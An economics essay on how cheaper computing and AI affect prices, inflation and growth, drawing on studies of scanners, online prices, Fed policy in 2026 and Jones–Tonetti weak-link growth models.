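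Suppose an insurer buys 10 hours of computing a month when an hour costs $1,000, and 100 hours when it costs $100. It saves $900 on each of the first 10 hours, or $9,000. Each of the other 90 hours is worth between $100 and $1,000 to the insurer, because it buys them at the lower price but not at the higher one. If their value declines steadily from $1,000 to $100, the insurer gains an average of $450 on each, or $40,500. In total, it is $49,500 a month better off, with a computing bill of $10,000.

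Bresnahan found that cheaper computing had produced a very large gain in banking, finance and insurance that computer manufacturers had not captured. This is good evidence that mainframes were worth far more than they cost, but weaker evidence about prices, because he inferred the gain from what financial firms were willing to pay for computing. Most of the gain would have reached those firms' customers if the firms competed hard, but otherwise the firms would have kept some of it as profit.

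The evidence for groceries is more direct. Barcode scanners arrived in American supermarkets in the early 1970s, and 10% of food stores had them by 1984. *Change at the Checkout* (Basker 2015) compares food prices across cities over time as stores installed scanners. Scanners lowered grocery prices by at least 1.4% in their first decade. A disproportionate share of the fall came from early adopters and from states with fewer restrictions on the other changes stores could make alongside scanners.

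In an earlier paper, *Raising the Barcode Scanner*, Basker (2012) matched store records from three censuses to the dates when stores installed scanners. Early scanners raised a store's output per worker by about 4.5% in the first few years. Prices fell by less, which makes sense because wages are only part of a grocer's costs. The gains were small compared with the cost of installing scanners, which helps explain why they spread slowly.

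Comparing each city with itself over time removes lasting differences between cities, so this design is stronger than a comparison of heavy and light users. But stores chose when to install scanners, and the early adopters may have been cutting prices anyway. The effect is also modest. A fall of 1.4% over a decade is about 0.14% a year, even though scanners were one of the most useful applications of computing in retail.

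Large retail chains went well beyond scanning by connecting their tills to warehouses and suppliers, so that sales determined what was delivered next. Retail productivity growth roughly tripled after 1995 in Stiroh's figures. Raffestin notes that trade and finance, two heavy users of IT, account for most of the gap in productivity growth that opened between the United States and Europe. But the chains also got bigger, bargained harder with suppliers and bought more goods from abroad. Each of these can lower prices even without computers, so the retail boom is poor evidence of how much computing contributed.

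Online shops allow another comparison, because they sell many of the same goods as ordinary shops. Goolsbee and Klenow (2018), in *Internet Rising, Prices Falling*, used sales records from Adobe Analytics, a service that online retailers use to track their sales. The data covered about 2 million products a month from January 2014 to September 2017, in 65 of the 211 detailed categories of the consumer price index (CPI). They calculated inflation from the prices people paid, weighted each category as the CPI does, and compared the result with the official index for the same categories.

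| Category | Yearly price change online | Official yearly price change |
|---|---|---|
| Information technology | −6.6% | −3.7% |
| Recreation goods | −6.1% | −3.0% |
| Household goods | −4.8% | −1.9% |
| Food and beverages | −0.9% | +0.3% |
| Clothing | −0.1% | +0.8% |
| Medicines and medical supplies | +1.3% | −0.2% |
| All 65 categories | −1.6% | −0.3% |

Prices rose more slowly online in every major group except medicines. Frequent sales might have distorted the index, because an index that links one month to the next may not return to its starting point after a price briefly drops and then recovers. To test for this, Goolsbee and Klenow added an imaginary thirteenth month to each year, with the same prices and quantities as the first. The index usually ended up too high, so the true gap was probably wider than 1.3 points.

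They also found that about half of online spending went on products that had not been on sale the year before. Shoppers who switch to a new product presumably think it is better value, and a standard index misses that benefit. Including it lowered their estimate of online inflation by another 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points a year, leaving out clothing, where fashion makes new products hard to interpret. The size of this correction depends on how similar people consider the old and new products. The correction may not widen the gap between inflation online and in ordinary shops, because ordinary shops get new products too, and the CPI data could not show how much people spent on them.

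It is less clear that the internet caused the gap. Adobe's figures leave out shipping charges, so they would count a retailer's price cut but miss an increase in its delivery fee. Online retailers may also sell different brands within the same category. But if shops lower their prices to match websites, the comparison understates the internet's effect.

The gap also applies to a small part of what people buy. The 65 categories make up 19% of the CPI, and about 10% of US retail spending was online at the time. Even if half of all spending in those categories had moved online and the official index had missed the whole difference, inflation would have been only about 0.12 percentage points a year lower than reported.

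### What the comparisons can't show

One problem with all these comparisons is that firms decide how much to computerise. In Cardona, Kretschmer and Strobel's 2013 survey of about 150 studies, as summarised by Saam and colleagues, the typical estimate was that 10% more IT capital went with about 0.5% to 0.6% more output. Estimates were generally smaller when researchers compared each firm or industry with itself over time, which suggests that some of the apparent benefit of computers comes from the kinds of firms that buy them.

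Imports can also distort the figures for output and productivity. Suppose a factory buys 100 parts at $10 each from an American supplier, then switches to identical imported parts at $6. Its bill drops from $1,000 to $600. If the price index doesn't record the switch as a price cut, the statistics show the factory making the same goods with 40% fewer parts. It looks much more productive, although it still uses 100 parts. Houseman and colleagues report an earlier estimate that the move to imported parts inflated real growth in US manufacturing by up to a fifth between 1997 and 2007.

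Computing may have caused some of the shift to imports, since computers make it easier to manage overseas suppliers. A study that removes the effect of imports would then also remove part of computing's effect, while one that leaves it in would count savings from lower foreign wages as an effect of computing.

The comparisons also miss any benefit that every industry shared. Suppose computing lowers costs by 1% a year in heavy users and 0.8% in light users. A comparison would find only the 0.2-point difference, although computing had lowered costs by at least 0.8% in both groups. This could happen if light users buy from heavy ones, as when a furniture maker with few computers pays for banking, telephone calls and freight. In *The transmission of shocks across sectors and the dynamics of sectoral prices*, a European Central Bank paper, Monti and Van Keirsbilck found evidence that price changes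 in one US sector spread to others through supply chains and affect overall inflation. In Raffestin's figures, counting suppliers' savings made the effect on prices more than a third larger than the direct effect alone.

Growth accounting gives a rough limit on how large the shared benefits of computing could have been. Gains beyond the ordinary return on computers should have appeared as total factor productivity growth in industries that do not make computers. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel estimate that this growth was strong in 1995–2004, so the shared benefits could have been large. It was close to zero in 2004–12, so by then the benefits were either small or offset by losses elsewhere.

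## Why the overall price level kept rising

Since 1955, average US consumer prices have fallen from one year to the next only once, in 2009, when oil prices collapsed during the financial crisis. Cheaper computing could hardly have changed this, because the Federal Reserve aims for prices to rise 2% a year and adjusts interest rates to get there, whatever technology does to costs. When some prices fall, its policy lets others rise faster.

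### How an inflation target offsets falling prices

Kevin Warsh (2026) called 2% inflation "a firm, fixed target" in *In Our Time*, his first speech as Fed chair at the Fed's annual Jackson Hole conference. For this target, the Fed measures inflation with the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, which covers more of what people consume than the CPI does.

Suppose prices in one sector fall 20% a year and that sector makes up 5% of what households buy. It takes one percentage point off average inflation. For the average to rise 2%, the other 95% of purchases have to contribute three points, so their prices must rise 3 ÷ 0.95, or about 3.2%. If the falling sector has a share s of spending, the other prices must rise by

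(2% + s × 20%) / (1 − s).

| Share of the sector whose prices fall 20% | Rise in other prices that keeps the average at 2% | Average inflation if other prices rose only 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 4.4% | −0.2% |

Households' own computers make up about 0.3% of the CPI, so they belong in the first row, where the offset is too small to notice. The price level would fall only in the last row if the central bank did nothing. The offset also shrinks over time unless people buy much more of the cheaper product. If the product's price falls 20% a year for ten years, it ends up 89% lower. If households still buy the same amount of everything, the product's share of their spending drops from 5% to about 0.4%.

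When average inflation runs below 2%, the Fed can cut short-term interest rates without knowing which prices technology has lowered. Cheaper borrowing leads households and firms to spend more, so sellers hire more staff and employers bid up wages. Prices then rise fastest where productivity grows slowly, as in Baumol's haircut example.

Faster productivity growth across the whole economy has a similar result. If workers' share of income stays constant, inflation equals wage growth minus productivity growth. Here is what happens when productivity growth doubles from 1.5% to 3% a year:

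| | Productivity growth | Wage growth | Inflation | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.5% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Faster productivity, wages grow as before | 3.0% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Faster productivity, central bank restores 2% inflation | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Workers can buy 3% more each year in both of the last two rows, because prices are nearly stable in one and raises are larger in the other. A central bank with a 2% inflation target steers the economy toward the last row, so even a large productivity gain from computing need not lower the price level.

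### When prices fell while output grew

The United States in the late nineteenth century came closer to the middle row. By standard historical estimates, consumer prices fell by about a third between 1870 and 1896, or roughly 1.5% a year, while real output more than doubled. Money wages changed little, so workers gained mostly because things got cheaper.

The United States had no central bank until 1913, so nobody had the job of increasing the money supply to keep up with output. From 1879 the country fixed the value of the dollar in gold, so the amount of money depended largely on how much gold it had. The growth of money, plus any growth in how often people spend each dollar, equals inflation plus the growth of output. If total spending can grow only 2.5% a year and output grows 4%, prices must fall about 1.5%.

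Railways, steel and farm machinery lowered costs enormously in these decades, but part of the deflation came from government policy. The government had issued paper money to pay for the Civil War, and afterward it held down the amount in circulation so that the dollar could return to its old value in gold.

The period after 1896 is better evidence that money determined the direction of prices. New mines in South Africa and the Klondike, and a chemical process for extracting gold from poor ore, increased the world's gold supply. US prices then rose until the First World War, even though factories were installing electric motors and technology kept improving.

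Falling prices also hurt borrowers, which the table doesn't show. A farmer who borrowed $1,000 for ten years while prices fell 1.5% a year had to repay dollars that bought about 16% more than the dollars he had borrowed. Debtors' anger helped make the currency the central issue of the 1896 presidential election, when William Jennings Bryan campaigned to add silver to the money supply.

Still, deflation doesn't always come with a slump. Atkeson and Kehoe (2004), in *Deflation and Depression*, examined 17 countries over more than a century. Outside the Great Depression, they found 73 episodes of deflation, 65 of them without a depression. Bernanke's account, in which a collapse in spending causes almost all deflations, fits the 1930s much better than the 1880s.

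### Inflation during the productivity revival

The productivity revival that began around 1995 is the best modern test of whether a surge in computing lowers inflation. The table compares Byrne and colleagues' productivity figures with the average yearly rise in the CPI.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | CPI inflation, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 1.56% | 5.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 3.06% | 2.4% |
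| 2004–2012 | 1.56% | 2.5% |

Productivity growth halved after 2004, but inflation barely changed. Productivity grew at the same rate in the first and last periods, yet inflation was more than twice as high in the first, when the Fed was slow to contain the oil shocks of the 1970s and then spent years bringing inflation down. Three periods are too few to establish much on their own, but they fit the idea that monetary policy sets the average inflation rate.

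Real wages only partly fit this pattern. Hourly pay for production and nonsupervisory workers rose about 0.9% a year faster than consumer prices in 1995–2004 and 0.4% a year faster in 2004–2012, but these gains were well below the growth in output per hour in both periods. Between 1974 and 1995 the same pay measure, which excludes benefits, rose more slowly than prices.

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006, suspected that productivity growth had revived before official statistics showed it. By September 1996 unemployment had fallen to 5.2%, and many economists thought anything much below 6% would make inflation climb. Several of the Fed's regional bank presidents wanted to raise interest rates. Greenspan argued for waiting, and the Fed held its rate at 5.25%.

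He used the same arithmetic as the wage table. Pay was rising a little faster and prices were steady, so profits should have been shrinking unless each worker was producing more. Profits were growing, but official figures showed little productivity growth, so he suspected the figures were wrong. Two Fed economists, Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman, broke the figures down by industry and found that they showed productivity falling for decades in many service businesses, which was hard to believe. Corrado later worked with Byrne on the IT price indexes that revised the official ones.

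Greenspan turned out to be largely right. Unemployment fell to an average of 4.0% in 2000, and CPI inflation was only 1.6% in 1998. Faster productivity growth brought lower unemployment and somewhat higher real pay at about the same inflation rate.

Other factors besides productivity helped keep inflation low. In 1998 Robert Gordon, who was sceptical about computers, pointed to several, including cheaper imports, slower growth in medical prices and new methods for calculating the CPI. Oil prices also collapsed that year. Greenspan also thought that workers were less willing to demand raises because they feared losing their jobs.

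Between June 1999 and May 2000, the Fed raised its interest rate six times, from 4.75% to 6.5%. Greenspan still believed in the productivity revival, but now argued that it was raising demand faster than supply. Share prices soared because investors expected higher profits, and households spent some of their new wealth before the economy could produce the extra goods. The 1990s are a precedent both for holding rates down during a productivity boom and for raising them.

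The Fed was not aiming for falling prices. In July 1996 Janet Yellen, then a Fed governor, persuaded most of her colleagues that inflation of about 2% was better than zero. She argued that because employers rarely cut pay in dollars, a little inflation lets real wages fall in struggling firms without layoffs. The Fed made the 2% target official in 2012.

### Comparing countries

Countries pay broadly similar prices for computers, so their inflation rates would be similar if computing costs determined inflation. But Turkey's inflation exceeded 50% a year throughout the 1990s, while Japan's consumer prices were slightly lower in 2012 than in 1998. Central banks can't always offset falling prices, though. The Bank of Japan had little room to cut interest rates because they were already close to zero.

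Some economists have looked for a smaller effect of digital technology on top of these differences. *The Effects of the Internet on Inflation* (Yi and Choi, 2005) pooled data on 207 countries from 1991 to 2000. Inflation was 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points lower for each additional percentage point of the population that used the internet. If internet use caused that whole difference, a 30-point rise in use would lower inflation by 1.2 to 3.9 points.

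That is too large to be believable. The internet spread in the same decade in which many governments ended very high inflation through monetary reform. Brazil's inflation fell from about 2,000% in 1994 to about 7% in 1997 because the country introduced a new currency and stricter policy, not because more people used the internet.

Csonto, Huang and Tovar (2019), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *Is Digitalization Driving Domestic Inflation?*, studied 36 advanced and emerging economies from 2000 to 2017. They measured digitalisation by the number of internet addresses allocated to each country and added this measure to a Phillips curve, an equation that explains inflation by an economy's spare capacity and expected inflation. They found that digitalisation lowered inflation, but only in the short run.

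An inflation target should make any effect on inflation short-lived, because central banks respond to lower inflation by bringing it back up. A short-run effect is therefore weak evidence on whether computing made goods cheaper relative to wages. The measure is indirect too, since a telecoms company can acquire a block of internet addresses years before local shops start selling online. Countries that acquire many addresses may also have central banks with better records on inflation.

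Narrower estimates show small effects. In the European Central Bank estimate mentioned earlier, a rise of 20 percentage points in the share of people who search for goods online would lower inflation in non-energy industrial goods by 0.5 percentage points. If these goods were a quarter of the consumer basket, overall inflation would fall by about 0.13 percentage points, which a central bank could easily offset.

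### AI and inflation in 2026

US inflation has been above target for more than five years. PCE inflation reached 3.8% in October 2026, and was 3.3% without food and energy, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). Consumer prices rose 22.0% in the five years to October 2026, or about 4.1% a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* (2026). At 2% a year, they would have risen 10.4%.

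Price increases are also widespread. Warsh reported in August that prices had risen more than 3% over the previous year in 54% of the 199 categories in the PCE index, compared with 32% in the two decades before the pandemic. Productivity is growing 2.1% a year, which is still about average.

Fed officials disagree about whether AI will help bring inflation down or is pushing it up. Warsh has made the optimistic case the longest. GlobeSt's *Trump's Fed Pick Faces Skepticism Over AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reports that in a December 2025 interview, before he became chair, he called AI "the most productivity-enhancing wave of our lifetimes" and said that productivity gains come before wage gains. If firms can produce more with the same workers and machines, the economy can grow faster without straining its capacity. The Fed could then keep rates lower than it otherwise would, as Greenspan did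 in 1996.

As chair he has been more cautious. At Jackson Hole he said the questions the Fed still has to answer include whether and when AI will cause "a significant, sustained rise in productivity". He set up a task force to study these questions, but said its recommendations would have no bearing on current decisions. Its leaders are the investor Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and the economist Charles Jones, according to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026). Jones, whose work on computing's share of income appears above, is on leave from Stanford at Anthropic, which sells AI models, so all three leaders invest in or work for companies that stand to gain from AI's success.

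On November 16, Fed chairman Warsh told a Fed conference that AI could speed up the discovery of new ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average. He also warned that share prices could fall and unemployment could rise. The Associated Press' *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (2026) notes that he did not mention inflation, although many of his colleagues blame data centres for rising prices.

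Those colleagues are looking at what AI companies are buying now. Business investment in equipment and intangibles such as software grew about 9% over the year to mid-2026, by Warsh's own figures, and AI probably accounted for more than half of this year's growth in capital spending. Data centres need chips, transformers, electricians and power long before they make any office worker more productive. *'Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the minutes of the Fed's October meeting, in which "many participants" said that demand from the AI buildout was straining supply and raising the prices of technology-related consumer goods. Several thought the pressure was spreading to other industries.

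Technology goods are too small a part of household spending to explain much inflation. Even the recent jump in computer prices added only about 0.03 percentage points to inflation. If data centres account for a noticeable part of the 1.8 points by which PCE inflation exceeds the target, they must be raising other prices, for example by bidding up wages, electricity and construction costs, or by increasing spending in general.

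Most officials put energy first among the causes, and the "vast majority" at the October meeting said that high energy prices were still adding to inflation. Oil prices had risen over the summer as tensions in the Middle East escalated, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, July 28–29, 2026* (2026). The current rush to build data centres could be prolonging inflation, but it can't have started it, because inflation went above target in 2021, years before the rush began.

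The labour market offers some support for the optimists. If pay is rising by somewhat less than 4% and output per hour by about 2%, the labour cost of each unit of output is rising by less than 2%, which would be consistent with the inflation target. Most officials in October judged that wage growth was consistent with it. But prices are rising much faster than unit labour costs, so energy, other costs or profits must account for the gap. Warsh noted in August that profits at the S&P 500's large companies had grown more than 20% in a year. Average hourly earnings barely kept up with prices in the year to June, so for now faster productivity growth is not reaching most workers as higher real pay.

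### Why faster productivity growth could raise interest rates

Even if Warsh is right about productivity, interest rates won't necessarily fall. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, has argued that faster productivity growth could raise them. The usual reasoning is that firms want to borrow more when AI makes investment more profitable, and people save less when they expect to be richer. Both raise the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy.

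A textbook formula gives a sense of the size. In a simple growth model, the neutral rate after inflation is

r = ρ + γ × g,

where g is the growth of consumption per person, ρ is how much people prefer to consume now instead of later, and γ is how strongly they want to keep consumption even over time. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth doubles from 1.5% to 3%, the neutral rate rises from 2.5% to 4%. With 2% inflation, that means an increase from 4.5% to 6%. A central bank that left its rate at 4.5% would be stimulating the economy, even though it had changed nothing.

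The formula assumes that everyone shares in the growth and expects it to last. If AI's gains went mostly to wealthy shareholders, who save more of their income, or if workers saved more because they feared for their jobs, the neutral rate would rise less and could even fall. Nobody can observe the rate directly, so the Fed would have to infer it from how the economy responds.

Markets already show signs of the effect. After the Fed's September meeting, Warsh attributed rising bond yields partly to stronger growth expectations and to the AI boom's demand for capital, according to EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* (2026). That is close to Jefferson's argument, so the two men disagree less than their public positions suggest. Warsh's case for lower rates depends on supply growing before demand for capital does, while Jefferson worries that demand will grow at the same time or sooner.

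Timing therefore matters more than whether AI will raise productivity at all. *The AI Moment?*, a San Francisco Fed speech on how monetary policy should respond to AI, uses the example of electricity, which took nearly 100 years to go from Michael Faraday's first generator to a boost in productivity growth. AI is spreading much faster, but spending on it has clearly arrived before any visible jump in economy-wide productivity. The evidence so far favors the officials who worry about near-term inflation. Some of them also expect AI to ease inflation eventually, according to Free Press Journal's *US Fed Rate Hike* (2026).

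### What the Fed has done

The Fed cut its rate by a total of 0.75 points in 2025 and has since reversed a third of that.

| Meeting in 2026 | Decision | Range afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| July 28–29 | No change | 3.50%–3.75% |
| September 15–16 | Raised by 0.25 points | 3.75%–4.00% |
| October 27–28 | No change | 3.75%–4.00% |

The Fed raised rates in September for the first time in three years, by a unanimous vote (Mueller, 2026, *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*). In October it voted 10 to 2 to hold them, with Fed governor Lisa Cook and Cleveland Fed president Beth Hammack wanting another increase. According to the minutes, the decision was "a close call", and almost all participants expected that more increases would be appropriate (Rogers, 2026, *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*).

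The next decision is due on December 9. In mid-November traders put the chance of a quarter-point increase at about 96% and the chance of a half-point increase at about 4%. Christopher Waller, another governor, has said he could support the larger increase because he fears that firms now treat price rises of about 3% a year as normal. John Williams, who heads the New York Fed, opposes a move that large.

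Higher interest rates can restrain inflation without much slowing the data-centre boom. Paul Donovan, an economist at the bank UBS, calls AI demand "largely beyond the Fed's reach" because the companies spending the money hardly respond to interest rates. To offset that demand, the Fed would have to slow the parts of the economy that do respond, such as housing, car sales and small businesses. In the worked example at the start of the section, falling prices in one sector let other prices rise faster than 2%. AI spending has the opposite effect, because it pushes some prices up and the others then have to rise more slowly. Much of the resulting slowdown falls on borrowers outside the AI boom.

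## Growth models in which the slowest tasks set the limit

Central banks steer average inflation, so better machines can permanently change only how much an hour of work buys. Some growth models imply that large gains of this kind would take decades, however good AI becomes, because output depends on the work that machines still do badly. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, proposed such a model. Drawing on Baumol's cost disease, they suggested that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, extended the model, fitted it to US data going back to 1950 and used it to forecast the effects of AI.

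### Output as a chain of tasks

In these models a firm has to complete many tasks to produce anything, and it gives each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. If a worker costs $30 an hour and checks ten invoices in that time, the firm automates the job once software can check an invoice for less than $3. Total output combines the tasks:

Y = [α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1)).

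Here Y₁ is the amount of the first task done, α₁ is its importance, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below one, no amount of one task can fully replace another. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links.

Suppose an insurer has two equally important tasks, checking paperwork and inspecting damaged houses, and σ is 0.5. Software speeds up the paperwork while the inspectors work as before.

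| Paperwork done | Inspections done | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 182 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 198 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 200 |

The first tenfold improvement raises output by 82% and the second by about 9%. However much the software improves after that, output cannot exceed 200.

Aghion and colleagues assumed that the productivity of people and machines in each task stays constant and that automation spreads at a given pace. They noted that growth could still explode if AI took over every task in production and research. In Jones and Tonetti's version, people and machines improve at different rates, and costs determine which tasks firms automate next.

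### If machines did some tasks perfectly

The insurer's limit of 200 is an example of a general formula. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The formula holds because each task's share of the total in the square brackets equals its share of costs. When σ is below one, the exponent on each task is negative, so a task's term shrinks to zero as the task becomes unlimited. The total then falls to 1−s times its previous value, and raising 1−s to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the formula.

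Jones and Tonetti apply it to software, which is about 2% of GDP, and to all cognitive work. For cognitive work they set s to one third, assuming that two-thirds of GDP goes to labour and that half of that pays for tasks someone could do remotely on a computer. The table adds a column in which cognitive work makes up half of all costs.

| σ | Software, 2% of costs | Cognitive work, one third | Cognitive work, one half |
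|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% | +19% |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | +35% |
| 0.5 | +2.0% | +50% | +100% |
| 0.75 | +6.2% | +238% | +700% |

For cognitive work at σ = 0.3, their March 2026 draft gives 18%, slightly below the formula's 19%. Jones's essay "AI and Our Economic Future" also gives 19%, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2026), but for AI replacing half of all inputs instead of a third. The formula gives the same result for half of inputs at σ = 0.2.

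The gain from infinite software grows without limit as σ approaches one. Infinite software would raise output by 20% when σ is 0.9 and multiply it by more than seven when σ is 0.99. When σ is below one, each doubling of software adds less to output than the one before, but when σ equals one, every doubling raises output by 1.4%, so output has no upper limit.

The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of σ, and the evidence for its value is indirect. Economists have mostly estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, not between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of such studies with a preferred value of 0.3 and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because when machines get cheaper, firms also use them for more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other. They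 also cite the fall in computers' share of income as evidence that it is low.

Jones also points out that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. This is little evidence about σ, because even if σ equals one, a 100-million-fold increase in computing with a 3% cost share would raise output by only about 74%.

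Other modellers choose higher values. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that models of AI-driven growth usually put the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, and uses 0.61. At 0.61, perfect automation of a third of the economy would raise output by 89%.

### What the formula leaves out

The condition that nothing else changes is a strong one, because it means that the people who used to do the automated tasks do nothing useful afterwards. In the lamps and haircuts example, all of the extra output came from former lamp makers cutting hair.

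Suppose cognitive work makes up one third of costs and σ = 0.3. If the displaced workers all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as existing workers, the amount of that work would roughly double, and output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. If investment then expanded the stock of machines in line with output, output would eventually be about 2.7 times as high. Accountants can't all become electricians in a year, so 19% may be a fair estimate of the first effect, but it is a poor estimate of the eventual one.

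Under the same assumption, a loss of productivity can reduce output far more than an equal gain raises it. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes two results from Jones and Tonetti's working paper. Making tasks worth 1% of GDP ten times more productive raises output by less than 1%, but making them ten times less productive cuts output by 68%. Both results assume σ = 0.2 and that every worker stays in place. If workers could move immediately to the failing tasks, output would fall by only about 6%. Jones takes this asymmetry as a warning that AI's harms, such as an attack on the financial system, could arrive faster than its benefits.

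### Where past growth came from

Jones and Tonetti first used the model to explain the past. They split growth in total factor productivity (TFP) into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's income share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement).

The baseline covers how fast people get better at the tasks they do, plus anything that helps all tasks equally. The second part is the extra gain from using machines, which improve faster than people.

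The baseline for US private business is calculated from the productivity of labour, which rose 2.3% a year. Automation contributed to that rise by concentrating the same workers on fewer tasks. Machines took over an estimated 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which at σ = 0.3 adds 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.4 points a year. Subtracting this leaves a baseline of about −0.1 points, so the machine bonus has to account for all of the 1.2% yearly growth in TFP. Since capital earned about 35% of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

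People barely improved in this calculation, but it credits education separately. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better today's graduates would be than 1950 graduates at inverting a matrix without a computer, and the answer is probably not much.

In the model, automating a task saves nothing at first. A car factory replaces a welder with a robot when the two cost the same per weld, and the savings come later as robots improve relative to welders.

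Machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. For their main historical result, Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if machines had improved as fast as they did but firms had never given them new tasks. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, whereas it actually rose to 42%. Further improvements would then have had little effect, and at least 87% of TFP growth since 1950 would not have happened.

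The share is smaller for single industries, partly because most of those calculations start in 1987. Freezing automation in that year would have reduced TFP growth by 57% for carmakers, 50% for both retailers and software publishers, and 20% for computer makers.

Computing fits this account well. Cheaper arithmetic saved less and less on the tasks that computers already did, and most of the benefit came from giving them new ones. A forecast made in 1974 with the formula for perfect automation would have missed this. Even if information technology had earned 5% of income, the formula at σ = 0.5 would have predicted that infinitely good computers would raise output by about 5%. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel estimate that computing raised output per hour by about 42% between 1974 and 2012. The formula leaves out that firms bought far more equipment, moved staff to other work and found new uses for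 computers.

### Two forecasts

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research. The resulting ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research.

Weak links slow this loop. In one forecast, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have historically. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. The numbers changed between the March draft and the slides Jones presented in May 2026. Both versions compare income per person with what it would be if growth stayed at its initial rate of about 2% a year.

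| Forecast | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Past continues: income in 2040 | 3% above trend | 4% above trend |
| Past continues: income in 2060 | 13% above trend | 15% above trend |
| Like the computer industry: growth in 2030 | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Like the computer industry: growth in 2040 | 9.6% | 13.0% |
| Like the computer industry: income in 2040 | 2.4 times trend | 3.2 times trend |

In the March draft, growth rises slowly if past trends continue, reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075. If every industry behaves like computers, growth in the model accelerates until income becomes infinite before 2060. Real income cannot be infinite, but the model includes no limits on land or energy that would prevent this.

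The explosion also requires that machines eventually be able to do every essential task. Jones and Tonetti tried a version in which 3% of tasks always need people. Growth then eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. In the slower forecast, this change makes no visible difference for about 75 years.

The two forecasts diverge because of how strongly the loop feeds itself. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number, Φ, which is roughly the percentage by which a 1% rise in output eventually raises output per person again through research. At 0.95, their value if the past continues, each round is a little smaller than the last. With population growing at rate n, growth settles at

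Φ × n / (1 − Φ),

which is 19% a year for n = 1%, though the economy takes well over a century to get there. For the computer industry Φ is 2.06, so each round is about twice as big as the one before. Even then the explosion takes about 40 years, because the loop starts small and people still do some of the essential tasks.

The simulation behind the faster forecast starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year in the March draft and 4.7% in the May slides, but actual US productivity growth is still about 2%. Such a boom might still come, but if machines everywhere began improving like computers only now, the figures forecast for 2040 would not be reached until the mid-2040s or later.

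Jones expects something between the two. In a Chinese translation of his essay, *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), he writes that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of the weak links. He adds that he finished the essay before Anthropic approached him about a job. In the May slides he predicted that AI would change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. His example of a slow transformation is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after the US military's 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

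### How much depends on a language model's estimates

The history and the forecasts both depend on the share of tasks that machines did in each decade, which no statistical agency records. Jones and Tonetti got it from ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and they call the measurement "heroic". They asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in selected years, then averaged the answers.

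The instructions given to the model may have caused errors. Those for carmaking tell it to consider "the fraction of farms" that have automated a task, which looks like a leftover from the agriculture version. More seriously, every task on the list had to exist 75 years ago. This excludes newer work done mostly by people, such as running websites or supporting software, so automation may look more complete than it is. Jones and Tonetti, though, would count most new work as a new way of doing an old task.

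They tested how much the estimates matter by cutting the automation rate in half:

| Sector | Machines' yearly advantage over people | With half the automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Private business | 3.6 points | 0.1 points |
| Agriculture | 3.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Computers | 9.5 points | 2.0 points |
| Motor vehicles | 5.5 points | 1.4 points |
| Retail trade | 8.5 points | 2.2 points |
| Software | 3.8 points | −1.0 points |

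For the economy as a whole, the advantage falls to only 0.1 points. If automation was slower, something else must have raised the productivity of labour, so the baseline rises from −0.1 to 1.1 points a year and explains almost all TFP growth. These figures are minimums, so the true advantage could be larger. But the method can no longer show that freezing automation in 1950 would have reduced growth by more than a few per cent.

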